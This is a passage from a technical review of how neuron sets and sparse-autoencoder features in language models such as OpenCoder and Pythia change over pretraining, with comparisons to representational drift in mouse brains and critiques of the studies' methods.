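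The neurons for a "for" loop are spread over all 24 layers rather than grouped in a compact module, and they overlap by only 0.25 to 0.27 with those for the same word in a comprehension, such as "[x for x in y]". Indented and unindented "for" are different tokens, and their sets of neurons overlap by 0.49 at the end of training. As a fraction of the noise ceiling, this overlap rose from 0.44 at the first checkpoint to 0.59. The fraction rose for all twelve constructs whose keyword has two such tokens, so part of the change in the sets is a shift from the token towards its grammatical role.

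### Behaviour flattens while the neurons change

For 16 constructs, the prompts contain positions where Python's grammar fixes or narrows the next token. For example, a colon must follow "for x in y". Wilam measured 24 loss curves at these positions. Between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens, 15 fell, 6 were flat and 3 rose. Over the remaining 96% of training, 20 were flat, 4 rose and none fell. Under the strictest definition of flat, 14 of the 24 rose, so the model may have become slightly worse at these positions.

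Where the grammar allows only one token, the loss levels off at about 0.09 nats, or a probability of about 0.91 for the right token, so little is left to learn. Where later code reuses a name, such as the loop variable x, the loss fell from about 6 nats to 2.5 and then stalled. Much lower values should be possible there, so the flat curve is weaker evidence that learning is complete. Some of the apparent floors also depended on the training conditions, since 7 of 23 curves dropped clearly below them during annealing.

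To measure reliance, Wilam set a construct's whole carrying set to zero and subtracted the average damage from random sets of the same size.

| Set removed | Tokens seen | Median extra loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs above the random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current set | 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| Current set | 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
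| Current set | 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |
| Set from 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.42 | 10 of 14 |

The model clearly depends on the current sets, but the evidence that this dependence kept growing to the end is weaker. The intervals at 84 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens overlap almost completely, and the sign tests compare each checkpoint with zero, not with the other checkpoints. By 84 billion tokens, the number of constructs whose set did more damage than each of 320 random sets had risen from two to eight, and it stayed at eight afterwards. However, standardising the activations more coarsely gives the same rising pattern, with medians of 0.25, 0.51 and 0.73 nats.

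The effects also differ greatly between constructs. Removing the set for "try" had an effect 5.95 nats larger than removing a random set, about fifteen times the median. Random sets may be too weak a control, because the neurons for the "for" loop are concentrated among neurons that belong to many constructs' sets, and removing them could impair the model's Python in general. Removing a different construct's set would be a stricter control.

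Most of a construct's early neurons had lost their importance by the end of pretraining. Removing the set identified at 84 billion tokens did 0.28 nats less damage than removing the current set (interval 0.11 to 0.77), and the early set's median effect was not significantly greater than that of a random set (p = 0.09). Wilam concludes that the function belongs to whichever neurons are in the set at the time.

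However, four of the 14 old sets still did more damage than any of the 320 random sets, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance. About 14% of the neurons in a typical old set, or roughly 1,000, are also in the current set, compared with 5% expected by chance. These shared neurons may account for the remaining effect.

### The change slows but does not stop

Over similar distances, and with noise subtracted, the sets change more slowly later in training.

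| Distance between checkpoints | Turnover beyond noise at the first reading | At the last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.54 (from 4.19 billion tokens) | 0.19 (just before 84 billion) |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | 0.40 (from 84 billion tokens) | 0.30 (near the end) |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | 0.53 (from 84 billion tokens) | 0.35 (near the end) |

Different constructs share some neurons, so a set that became as different from its former self as it is from another construct's set would show turnover beyond noise of only 0.73 to 0.80. Near the end of training, turnover over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was still about two fifths of that maximum. Wilam also compared the scores of all neurons, with no cutoff, and found that change over the longest distance fell by about half, so the 5% cutoff isn't responsible for the slowdown.

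No construct met the corrected settling rule. This makes an abrupt settling between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens very unlikely, but a gradual settling late in training remains possible. The slowdown in the table is consistent with the early part of a gradual settling.

The small overlap between the old and final sets also means that any permanent core of neurons already in place by 84 billion tokens can make up at most about a sixth of a typical set, allowing for noise.

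The sets had already formed by the first checkpoint. Agreement between the two batteries was as high there as at any later checkpoint, and for 167 of the 169 constructs, 5% of the neurons accounted for at least half of the squared response.

### Neurons that leave and come back

Across all constructs, neurons left a set about 18 million times between neighbouring checkpoints. In 57% of these cases, the neuron later returned to the same set, typically after about 10,000 steps. Only 17% of the comparison neurons, which were outside the set at the same moment, later entered it. Whole sets didn't come back. For 167 constructs, each checkpoint's set was always most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct, from which training draws a changing sample.

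The gap between 57% and 17% overstates how special the pool is. A third of departing neurons were still in the top 10%, while most of the comparison neurons probably ranked much lower. A neuron whose average score is near the cutoff would leave and return repeatedly even if suitability varied smoothly across all neurons. Measurement noise explains little of the pattern, since in 92.5% of departures the score fell by more than the difference between the two batteries. Real fluctuations around a fairly stable average could explain much more.

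### Representational drift in the brain

OpenCoder's turnover resembles the representational drift that neuroscientists see in animals. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings from mice that had learned to turn left or right in a virtual maze. The animals' behaviour was stable, but an earlier analysis of the same recordings had found that 60% of the neurons strongly tuned to a location in the maze changed their tuning within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days.

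On any one day, Rule and colleagues could read the animal's position and movement from about ten well-chosen neurons. The best neurons to use kept changing, and no more than 1% of the recorded cells were always among the most useful tenth. A decoder fitted on one day was less accurate on other days, but a single decoder fitted to several days together worked better than it would have if the drift were purely random.

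The parallel with OpenCoder is close but incomplete. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations can tell whether a construct's word is in its role with a median accuracy of about 99.8% at 4.19 billion tokens, and accuracy is just as high at later checkpoints. *Calibrated concept profiles* fitted a new classifier at each checkpoint, just as the mouse decoders were refitted each day. The results therefore show that the information is still present, but not that a classifier trained earlier could still extract it. Testing that would require applying a classifier trained at 84 billion tokens to the final model.

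*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines drift as change in a task's representation that doesn't tend to return to its starting point and doesn't affect performance on the task. After 84 billion tokens, OpenCoder's neuron sets, each taken as a whole, fit that definition, at least at the positions where loss is flat. Individual neurons fit it less well because many of them return.

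### Free diffusion: noise moves the weights

Wilam considers five possible causes of the continuing turnover. The one with the most developed theory is free diffusion, in which random variation between training batches keeps moving the weights in directions that don't affect the loss. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked this out for a linear network that learns to reproduce its input x:

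output = W U x = (W Q)(Q⁻¹ U) x

U produces the hidden layer's activations and W turns them into the output. Inserting a rotation Q changes every hidden unit's activation but leaves the output the same. Many sets of weights therefore solve the task equally well, and they form something like the floor of a valley in the loss.

The network trains on one random example at a time. If a step carries the weights up the side of the valley, later steps pull them back down. Nothing pulls them back along the floor, so movements in that direction add up to a random walk. With inputs drawn from a standard bell curve, the hidden representation drifts at a rate of

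D = η³ γ⁴ (n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

per step, where η is the learning rate, γ is the strength of weight decay and n is the number of input dimensions. Halving the learning rate makes the drift eight times slower. Squaring the size of a step gives two of the three powers of η. The third arises because the weights are pushed along the valley only while they are slightly off its floor, and the squared size of that deviation is proportional to η.

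The theory also predicts slower drift for inputs the network sees often. In a large network where one input makes up half of all examples, the theory's formulas put its drift rate at about 46% of the others'. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov wanted to explain the finding that daily exposure to an odour roughly halves the drift of its representation in mice. This isn't a general rule in brains, because *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* notes that experience seems to make the tuning of place cells, which respond to an animal's location, less stable.

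The frequency prediction failed in OpenCoder. At each of 19 early checkpoints, Wilam correlated how common a construct is with the share of its neurons that stayed in the set. The theory predicts a positive correlation, but the median was −0.07, and no checkpoint showed a significant positive one. A pilot study with 30 constructs had found a correlation of +0.54, but this did not replicate with 162 constructs.

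This failure may be only weak evidence against the theory, because the predicted effect is tiny for rare inputs. For an input that makes up 1% of examples, the formula for small frequencies gives a drift rate only about 1.2% below that of the others, which is too small a difference for this experiment to detect. Wilam also estimated frequency from Python files, although the model saw similar loops and conditions in many other languages.

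The slowdown is a bigger problem for free diffusion. In the theory, once the network has learned the task, it drifts at a constant rate if the learning rate is constant. OpenCoder's learning rate stayed constant until annealing, but turnover over a fixed distance kept falling.

### The weights move less than a free walk would

The weights themselves slow down too. Wilam assumes an Adam-type optimiser, which moves each weight by about η per step whatever the size of the gradient. If D successive steps were independent, many of them would cancel, and the typical distance travelled would be

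free walk = η √D

If every step went in the same direction, the distance would be ηD. OpenCoder's learning rate was 0.0003, so a free walk of 1,000 steps covers about 0.0095. Wilam measured how far the three MLP weight matrices actually moved in layer 12, the only layer examined.

| Steps between checkpoints | Free walk | Measured share of it | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.0048–0.0064 |
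| about 25,000, early in training | 0.047 | 0.65 | 0.031 |
| about 25,000, late in training | 0.047 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

Wilam interprets the fall from 0.65 to 0.30 as a walk confined to a shrinking region, with successive steps increasingly cancelling out. Smaller individual steps could also produce this fall, and Adam's steps do shrink when successive gradients point in different directions. There are no late checkpoints 1,000 steps apart that might distinguish the two explanations.

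During training, the weights of the neurons that carry Python grammar moved as far as those of random neurons in the same layer, to within 1.4%.

Growing weights may explain another part of the slowdown. The three matrices grew by 81% to 89% in overall size during pretraining. A step of the same size turns a longer weight vector through a smaller angle, so a neuron's response would change less even if the steps didn't shrink.

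Brain recordings also deviate from the simplest random walk, though perhaps in a different way. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) found that drift in two areas of the cortex doesn't match a random walk whose steps follow a bell curve. They compare steady small changes with abrupt jumps in a few cells at a time. The same test on individual OpenCoder neurons would show whether turnover comes from gradual change or sudden switches.

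Another theory predicts a slowdown at a constant learning rate. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained small networks long after their loss had stopped falling. Noise moved the weights towards flatter parts of the low-loss region, where small weight changes affect the loss less. Fewer units stayed active, and those that did became more specific. The drift became aimless only after this directed phase. The pattern appeared in nearly all of their 1,151 simulations, including runs with Adam and no added noise.

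Some of this matches OpenCoder, where the raw response to most constructs shrank while loss at the fixed positions stayed mostly flat. The response to the "for" loop fell by 48% between the first checkpoint and the last. A loss of active units is harder to see, because the share of neurons that belong to no construct's set fell from 23% to 11%, so more neurons took part, at least by this measure. A more direct test would be to measure whether OpenCoder's weights moved towards flatter regions, which nobody has done.

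### Displacement by new learning

Turnover might also come from competition between functions. As the model learns other functions, training could reuse a construct's neurons for them and move the construct to new neurons. If so, turnover should be highest where new learning is most intense and few unused neurons remain.

The evidence for competition is mixed, and Wilam calls the support weak. A construct's set of neurons turned over slightly more when other constructs' sets were growing more. The rank correlation was only 0.09, though it was positive in 18 of 19 comparisons. Of the neurons that clearly left a set, 97% joined another construct's set, compared with 88% expected by chance. But turnover didn't follow how quickly each layer ran out of unused neurons, and neurons that belonged to many sets changed membership least, although competition should affect them most.

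Experiments on networks that learn a series of tasks make the idea more plausible. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), holding the first task's representation in place reduced drift but made the network worse at learning new tasks. Pretraining mixes all its material from the start, so the pressure on old neurons to change may be weaker. That pressure could still be considerable in OpenCoder, because its loss on its training text kept falling after the loss at the fixed positions had flattened.

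### Branching into related functions

A neuron could leave a construct's set because its role widens. For example, a neuron for loops might start responding to comprehensions too, and respond less to loops. Wilam takes this idea, called branching, from an essay by Cammarata about vision models. If branching is the cause, the neuron's score for a related construct should rise as it leaves the set.

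When a neuron left one construct, its scores for constructs sharing a token with that one rose 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as expected in three pairs of checkpoints, but the prompts themselves could cause this. For instance, "range" appears in many of the loop prompts and not in the out-of-role prompts, so neurons for "range" can enter the loop's set. Without such cases, the ratios dropped to between 0.65 and 0.86. For constructs in the same grammatical family, the effect never exceeded chance.

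Branching therefore has no support in OpenCoder, but the test was a poor one because all 49 pairs of constructs related by a token also share that token in their basic structures. A proper test would need prompts that separate related constructs.

### Equivalent implementations

Wilam favours the explanation that many different sets of neurons can do the same job and that training moves the model among them. If so, the model's behaviour should stay steady while the set of neurons changes, and some neurons should leave the set and later return. All three occurred, and nothing in the data contradicts the explanation.

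This explanation is also the least likely to fail, because any network whose behaviour stays the same while its important neurons change has, almost by definition, found more than one way to do the task. It doesn't explain what moves the network from one solution to another, how fast it moves or why the movement slows. *Stability through plasticity* models drift as random movement of the weights in directions that don't affect the output, and explicitly leaves open whether noisy gradients, new learning or something else drives it. Wilam likewise treats free diffusion and equivalent implementations as two descriptions of one process, in which noise moves the weights within a region of equally good solutions.

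Later layers probably have to keep adjusting as well. In a theoretical network in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, performance stayed good while the hidden layers drifted, because training continually realigned the output weights. Performance got worse when the output weights were frozen and the hidden layers drifted without a learning signal. If OpenCoder works similarly, the neurons chosen at 84 billion tokens could lose their influence partly because later layers stopped using their output, even when their own responses changed little. This kind of rewiring happened in Pythia-1B, where the agreement neurons stayed in place while the heads that carried their signal changed.

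### Weight decay

Many training setups use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It can change neurons even where changing them wouldn't reduce the loss, so it could also cause turnover at positions the model has already learned. The OpenCoder release doesn't specify the optimiser or the decay setting. At the training software's default setting, decay would account for only a small fraction of the measured movement, and the weights grew, whereas decay alone would have shrunk them. Wilam therefore doesn't consider decay a main cause but can't rule out that it contributed.

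Decay and diffusion aren't independent either. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's formula, drift is proportional to nearly the fourth power of the decay strength, so there is no drift without decay. This is partly because their task is simple. Without decay, the network could reproduce every input perfectly, and the gradients would vanish. A language model can never predict every token with certainty, so it has noisy gradients even without decay.

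### Training the same model on two schedules

The strongest test Wilam proposes is to train one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and to save checkpoints early enough to see the sets form. If gradient noise drives the turnover, the turnover should slow sharply as the learning rate falls. If new learning drives it, the turnover should instead follow how much each model is still learning.

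OpenCoder's annealing phase resembles this experiment, but it changed the training data as well as lowering the learning rate. Turnover slowed for all 169 constructs after the phase branched off at 1.57 trillion tokens, and either change could have been the cause. Huang and colleagues took 84% of the annealing text from the original mixture and used algorithmic and synthetic code for the rest. The phase is also short, at about 100 billion tokens, or 6% of the training before it. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) gives 20% as the usual length for such a phase.

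Even training on the same text with two learning-rate schedules wouldn't completely separate the causes. Lowering the learning rate often lets a model's loss fall further, so it changes what the model is learning as well as how noisy its steps are. It would help to compare the two runs at equal loss as well as at equal token counts, and to repeat each schedule with several seeds, because two runs can differ by chance.

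The evidence from existing models doesn't support a simple answer. In OLMo-7B, the set of top neurons for factual prompts seemed to change faster even as the learning rate fell.

Continuing training from an OpenCoder checkpoint with the original data and a lower learning rate would take less compute. However, the released checkpoints lack the optimiser's internal state, so restarting would disturb training, and the experiment would need a control run restarted at the old rate. Measuring another model is easier. The OpenCoder results come from a single training run, but the prompts work with other tokenizers. In Pythia-1.4B, 166 of the 188 constructs pass the token check, nearly as many as in OpenCoder.

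## Features found by sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The neuron sets for Python grammar in OpenCoder kept changing, but the model could still have represented a "for" loop by the same feature, or direction in activation space, throughout. The set can change without changing the feature if training shifts part of a function from one neuron to another that writes in the same direction. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what function a neuron has kept or lost. Some researchers therefore track features instead. But a feature has no index number and exists only relative to the tool that found it, so a difference between two runs of the tool can look like a change in the model.

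### Separate autoencoders or one crosscoder

One approach is to train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For a residual-stream vector x, their autoencoder computes

```
f    = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂    = W_dec f + b_pre
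loss = ‖x − x̂‖²
```

TopK keeps the 32 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The entries of f are the feature activations, and each column of W_dec is one feature's output direction. The dictionary has 64 features per channel, or 49,152 for Pythia-160M.

To match features, they run the autoencoders from two neighbouring checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens and correlate every old feature's activations with every new feature's. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose old feature A correlates at 0.9 with new feature X and 0.8 with Y, while old feature B correlates at 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. The algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6, because pairing A with X would leave B with Y, for a total of only 1.0. They count a pair as the same feature if its correlation is at least 0.5. Old features left unmatched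 are classed as having died, and unmatched new ones as born.

The alternative is a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for all checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained theirs with this objective, where a_t(x) is the activation vector of checkpoint t on token x:

```
f(x)   = σ( Σ_t W_enc(t) a_t(x) + b_enc )
â_t(x) = W_dec(t) f(x) + b_dec(t)
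loss   = Σ_t ‖a_t(x) − â_t(x)‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω( f_i(x) · ‖W_dec,i(t)‖ )
```

Each feature has a single activation f_i(x) for all checkpoints but a different output direction at each one. The second term of the loss, in which Ω is a penalty function, keeps the number of active features small. It also shrinks a feature's output direction towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help with reconstruction, so the length of the direction indicates how strongly the feature is present. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect features in each checkpoint's activations. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length of the output direction.

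Crosscoders don't require matching features between checkpoints, but each feature has a single activation shared across checkpoints, so it is hard for them to represent a feature whose firing pattern changes gradually. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint can represent such a change, but they may find different features even when the model hasn't changed.

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by changing the language model itself. In all but the last two layers, the model keeps only the 64 largest channels, so the channels act as features and have fixed indices. The change lowered the largest model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 64% to 33%, where guessing would give about 25%. The method also can't be applied to already trained models such as Pythia and OLMo.

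### About fifty persistent features in Pythia

Stecher and colleagues examined four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They call a feature a carrier (here, a persistent feature) if its chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. By step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 (73%) and 29 of the 49 (59%) were present. Pythia-160M's loss was still above 5 nats then, compared with about 2.9 at the end. They conclude that the first 1% of training largely selects these features and that the rest adjusts the model around them.

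The definition builds in part of this result. A feature born at step 80,000 can appear at only three checkpoints, so it can't qualify even if it lasts to the end. Stecher and colleagues point out that stricter thresholds give a higher share of early births in Pythia-160M, but that follows from the definition too:

| Checkpoints required | Latest possible birth | Persistent features | Present by step 1,000 |
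|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | step 40,000 | 51 | 37 (73%) |
| 5 of 6 | step 10,000 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
| 6 of 6 | step 1,000 | 37 | 37 (100%) |

The same 37 features appear in every row, and the percentage rises only because features that formed later drop out. The table does show that every feature that was present at step 1,000 and lasted for four checkpoints lasted for all six.

Following features forward from step 1,000 gives a very different impression, because the 37 persistent features are only about 1% of the 3,198 that were active in Pythia-160M at that step. It's unclear whether the other 99% all disappeared. Stecher and colleagues report that 43% of the features in the broadest quarter at step 1,000, meaning those with the most varied firing patterns, survived to the end. That would be about 340 features, all of which should meet the definition of persistent. One of their table captions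 lists further criteria, including that a persistent feature's firing pattern must contain those of many other features, which may explain why they counted only 37. If so, the number of features that lasted could be several times 51.

Feature births became rarer after step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues count each token on which a new feature fires. This count fell from 1.29 million between steps 0 and 1,000 to 154,000 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, although the second interval is nine times as long. Their headline figure, a fortyfold fall in births per step, is less reliable because dividing by the number of steps causes the same problem here as in Wilam's early draft.

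The clearest disappearance of features came late in training, in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000 while the model's loss kept falling. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data barely changed the final number, so undertraining probably doesn't explain the drop. The activations themselves also went from 84 effective dimensions to about 13 by the end. But replacing this layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing them with their average. The autoencoder therefore describes the layer badly, and the lost features may not correspond to functions the model lost.

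### What removing them does

To test whether the model depends on the persistent features, Stecher and colleagues removed them from all four layers at once and measured how much the loss rose beyond the increase caused by the autoencoders' imperfect reconstruction. They compared this rise with the rise from removing similar numbers of other features. Roughly, a broad feature fires on most of the tokens that activate each of at least ten other features.

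| Features removed | Pythia-160M, extra loss in nats (95% interval) | Pythia-410M, extra loss in nats (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, the persistent features clearly matter more than either control group. In Pythia-160M, their interval overlaps with the one for broad features, the more important control group. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for their 0.33-nat difference would be roughly −0.2 to 0.8. Comparing the two removals on the same passages might narrow this interval, but Stecher and colleagues don't report that comparison. They emphasise a 91-fold gap between persistent and narrow features in Pythia-160M, but that ratio means little because one of the two estimates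 is indistinguishable from zero. In Pythia-410M, the same ratio is about 2.

The intervals come from resampling 32 passages of text, so they don't show how much the result would vary with different control features. Wilam, by comparison, used 320 random sets. Stecher and colleagues also describe their ablation method inconsistently, in one place as setting features to zero and in another as replacing them with their average. The two can give very different results for a feature that is always active.

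Nearly all the damage in Pythia-160M comes from removing 19 of the 51 features. A language model labelled each feature from the eight tokens that activate it most, and its labels for these 19 had low confidence scores. Many of the 19 respond to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, or to the replacement characters that appear when a tokenizer splits one character into several bytes. Removing the 19 raises the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55), while removing the other 32, which respond to recognisable patterns such as word endings and connectives like "although", raises it by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17). No measurable effect remains in this model without the byte-level features, although Stecher and colleagues argue that their result holds without them.

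Detectors for broken characters are unlikely to matter this much for ordinary English. The very wide interval suggests that a few of the 32 passages account for much of the damage, perhaps because they contain a lot of non-English text. The features may also do something that isn't apparent from their top eight tokens.

They may help to reconstruct massive activations, which usually occur at the first token. Stecher and colleagues don't mention excluding first tokens, and they measured very large values in the same kind of data. In layer 5 of the finished Pythia-160M, the largest channel value is 290, while the whole residual stream vector has an average length of 17.8. Because the autoencoder is trained to minimise squared error, missing such a value entirely would add over 250 times as much to the loss as missing a typical token's whole vector. Training therefore strongly favours learning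 features for these tokens.

Such tokens can also make features look persistent. Suppose two features have unrelated activations with a standard deviation of 1 on most of the 20,000 tokens, but both reach 300 on the same 20 tokens. Their correlation would be 0.99, above the 0.5 needed for a match. De Varda and colleagues left out first tokens for this reason. Repeating the matching and ablation without first tokens would show how much of the effect depends on those tokens, and so whether these features serve the attention sink.

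### Firing patterns and output directions

The tokens on which a persistent feature fires settle much earlier than its output direction. By step 1,000, its firing pattern already closely resembles the final one, but its output direction is almost unrelated to the final direction. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the final features' output directions with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the features.

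The matching procedure may exaggerate this difference because it excludes features whose firing patterns change but not those whose directions change. Almost any feature would probably give the same transplant result, since later layers respond to particular directions, and writing along an old direction loses the signal and adds noise. Applying the same transplant to features that aren't persistent would show whether the persistent ones respond differently.

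Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist, using six properties of their firing patterns. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen persistent feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen feature that did not persist, and guessing would give 0.50.

An AUC of 0.80 wasn't enough to produce a usable list of the features that will last, because only 37 of the 3,198 features in Pythia-160M are persistent. The 37 features with the highest scores included only four persistent ones, a precision of 10.8%. That is 9.3 times better than chance, so persistence isn't random. The top 370 had a precision of 4.6%, which means that they contained about 17 of the 37 persistent features.

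### How far two autoencoders agree

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations often find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for an MLP block of Pythia-160M and 30% for one in the larger Llama 3 8B. A feature counted as shared if its input and output directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

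Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement with a looser test that compares only output directions. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About half the features reappeared in nearly all of them, and 10% in almost none. The share that reappeared in almost none fell with more training but levelled off at about 8%.

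These autoencoders were trained on a billion activations or more, while those of Stecher and colleagues were trained on about 256,000 (4,000 batches of 64). That difference could matter a great deal, because longer training increases agreement between autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) also shows that TopK is sensitive to small changes. In five pairs of public autoencoders for neighbouring Pythia layers, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases.

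Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds and with more autoencoder training. The number of persistent features varied by no more than 12% across seeds, but they don't report whether the same features persisted. It would be more useful to estimate a noise ceiling by training two autoencoders on a single checkpoint and counting how many features match at a correlation of 0.5. If only a few percent matched, the apparent loss of 99% of the features from step 1,000 would be weak evidence that the model had changed.

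Disagreement between autoencoders could also explain why removing persistent features raises the loss so much. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues compared features that nearly every autoencoder finds with features that almost none of the others find. The reliably found features fire more than twice as often, so the researchers compensated by removing four times as many of the others. Removing the reliably found features still raised the loss far more. The comparison used a single finished model, so training history played no part in it. To count as persistent, a feature has to appear in at least four independently trained autoencoders, which favours features that any autoencoder would find.

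This may also be why broad features seem to last longer, since features that fire rarely are harder to find again even when the model is unchanged. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training several autoencoders on each checkpoint, keeping only the features that every autoencoder finds, and comparing the load of old and newly formed features among these.

Some features may seem to disappear between checkpoints only because the autoencoder describes the same subspace with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unreliable features differ between seeds but together span nearly the same subspace. In a synthetic test with known features, those confined to a shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always did. An autoencoder can divide such a plane into features in many equally good ways, so two checkpoints could seem to have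 different features even if the plane and the information in it stayed the same.

The step 0 results need similar caution. Stecher and colleagues report that about a third of the persistent features were already weakly active in the untrained network. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 and found that hardly any features reappeared reliably, though automatic labelling could still produce plausible descriptions of the features.

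### Thirty-two checkpoints in one dictionary

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints and 800 million tokens. They found two broad groups of features. The first group exists in the untrained network, weakens suddenly and recovers around step 128, then slowly fades. Features in the second mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and reach full strength at various later points.

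This timing suggested two phases of learning. In the statistical phase, the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions quickly come to match these simple statistics, and its loss approaches the lowest value they allow. Most of the specific features form in the feature phase, which begins around step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues have no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, so they can't tell whether a feature formed during the statistical phase or was just appearing as the feature phase began.

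Ge and colleagues also measured how much room features have. If d_i is the output direction of feature i and d̂_i is the same direction scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²

A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, while two equally strong features with the same direction score 1/2 each. The sum of these scores fell early in training and rose again around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the number of channels in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that the original features are squeezed together to make room for new ones. Most features also change direction at the turning point. Their directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly at right angles, and they rotate more slowly after that.

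More complex features tend to reach full strength later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Most features lasted once they formed. Ge and colleagues count a feature as present while the length of its output direction is above 0.3, and most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This percentage understates how persistent the features were after forming, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 21 checkpoints (66%), and it would have to be present at 20 of them to pass 60%.

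The crosscoder result differs sharply from the result with separate autoencoders, in which 1% of features persisted from step 1,000, even though both concern Pythia-160M. The two methods probably err in opposite directions. Separate autoencoders can lose a feature that is still there, while a crosscoder's limited dictionary favors reusing the same feature at many checkpoints. The true persistence rate probably lies between the two results, but neither study allows a good estimate of it.

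Ge and colleagues found direct evidence that dictionary size affects how long features seem to last. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one feature was active for the concept of long stretches of repeated text. But the number of different features that filled this role over training grew from three in a dictionary of 6,144 features to eight in a dictionary of 98,304. A researcher using the largest dictionary would see a series of features appear and disappear, while one using the smallest would see a few long-lived features. Ge and colleagues describe this splitting of a concept across several features as rare and say that it mainly affects features that fire often.

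Splitting may also affect their results on subject–verb agreement. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first. The largest contribution shifted among three other features, which mark either the phrase after the subject or the end of that phrase. Two of the three respond to the end of the phrase, so at least part of this shift could be one function divided between two features. Removing a few dozen of the top features was enough to disrupt agreement at every checkpoint.

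### New features after accuracy levels off

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on just three checkpoints at a time and asked when each feature affects a task. They worked with Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, mainly on subject–verb agreement. A feature's indirect effect IE is the change in the model's preference between the right and wrong verb when the feature is set to zero, which they estimate from gradients. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is its share of the total over the three checkpoints:

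RelIE_i(c) = |IE_i(c)| / ( |IE_i(c₁)| + |IE_i(c₂)| + |IE_i(c₃)| )

If a feature has effects of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, its shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Feature in Pythia-1B | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

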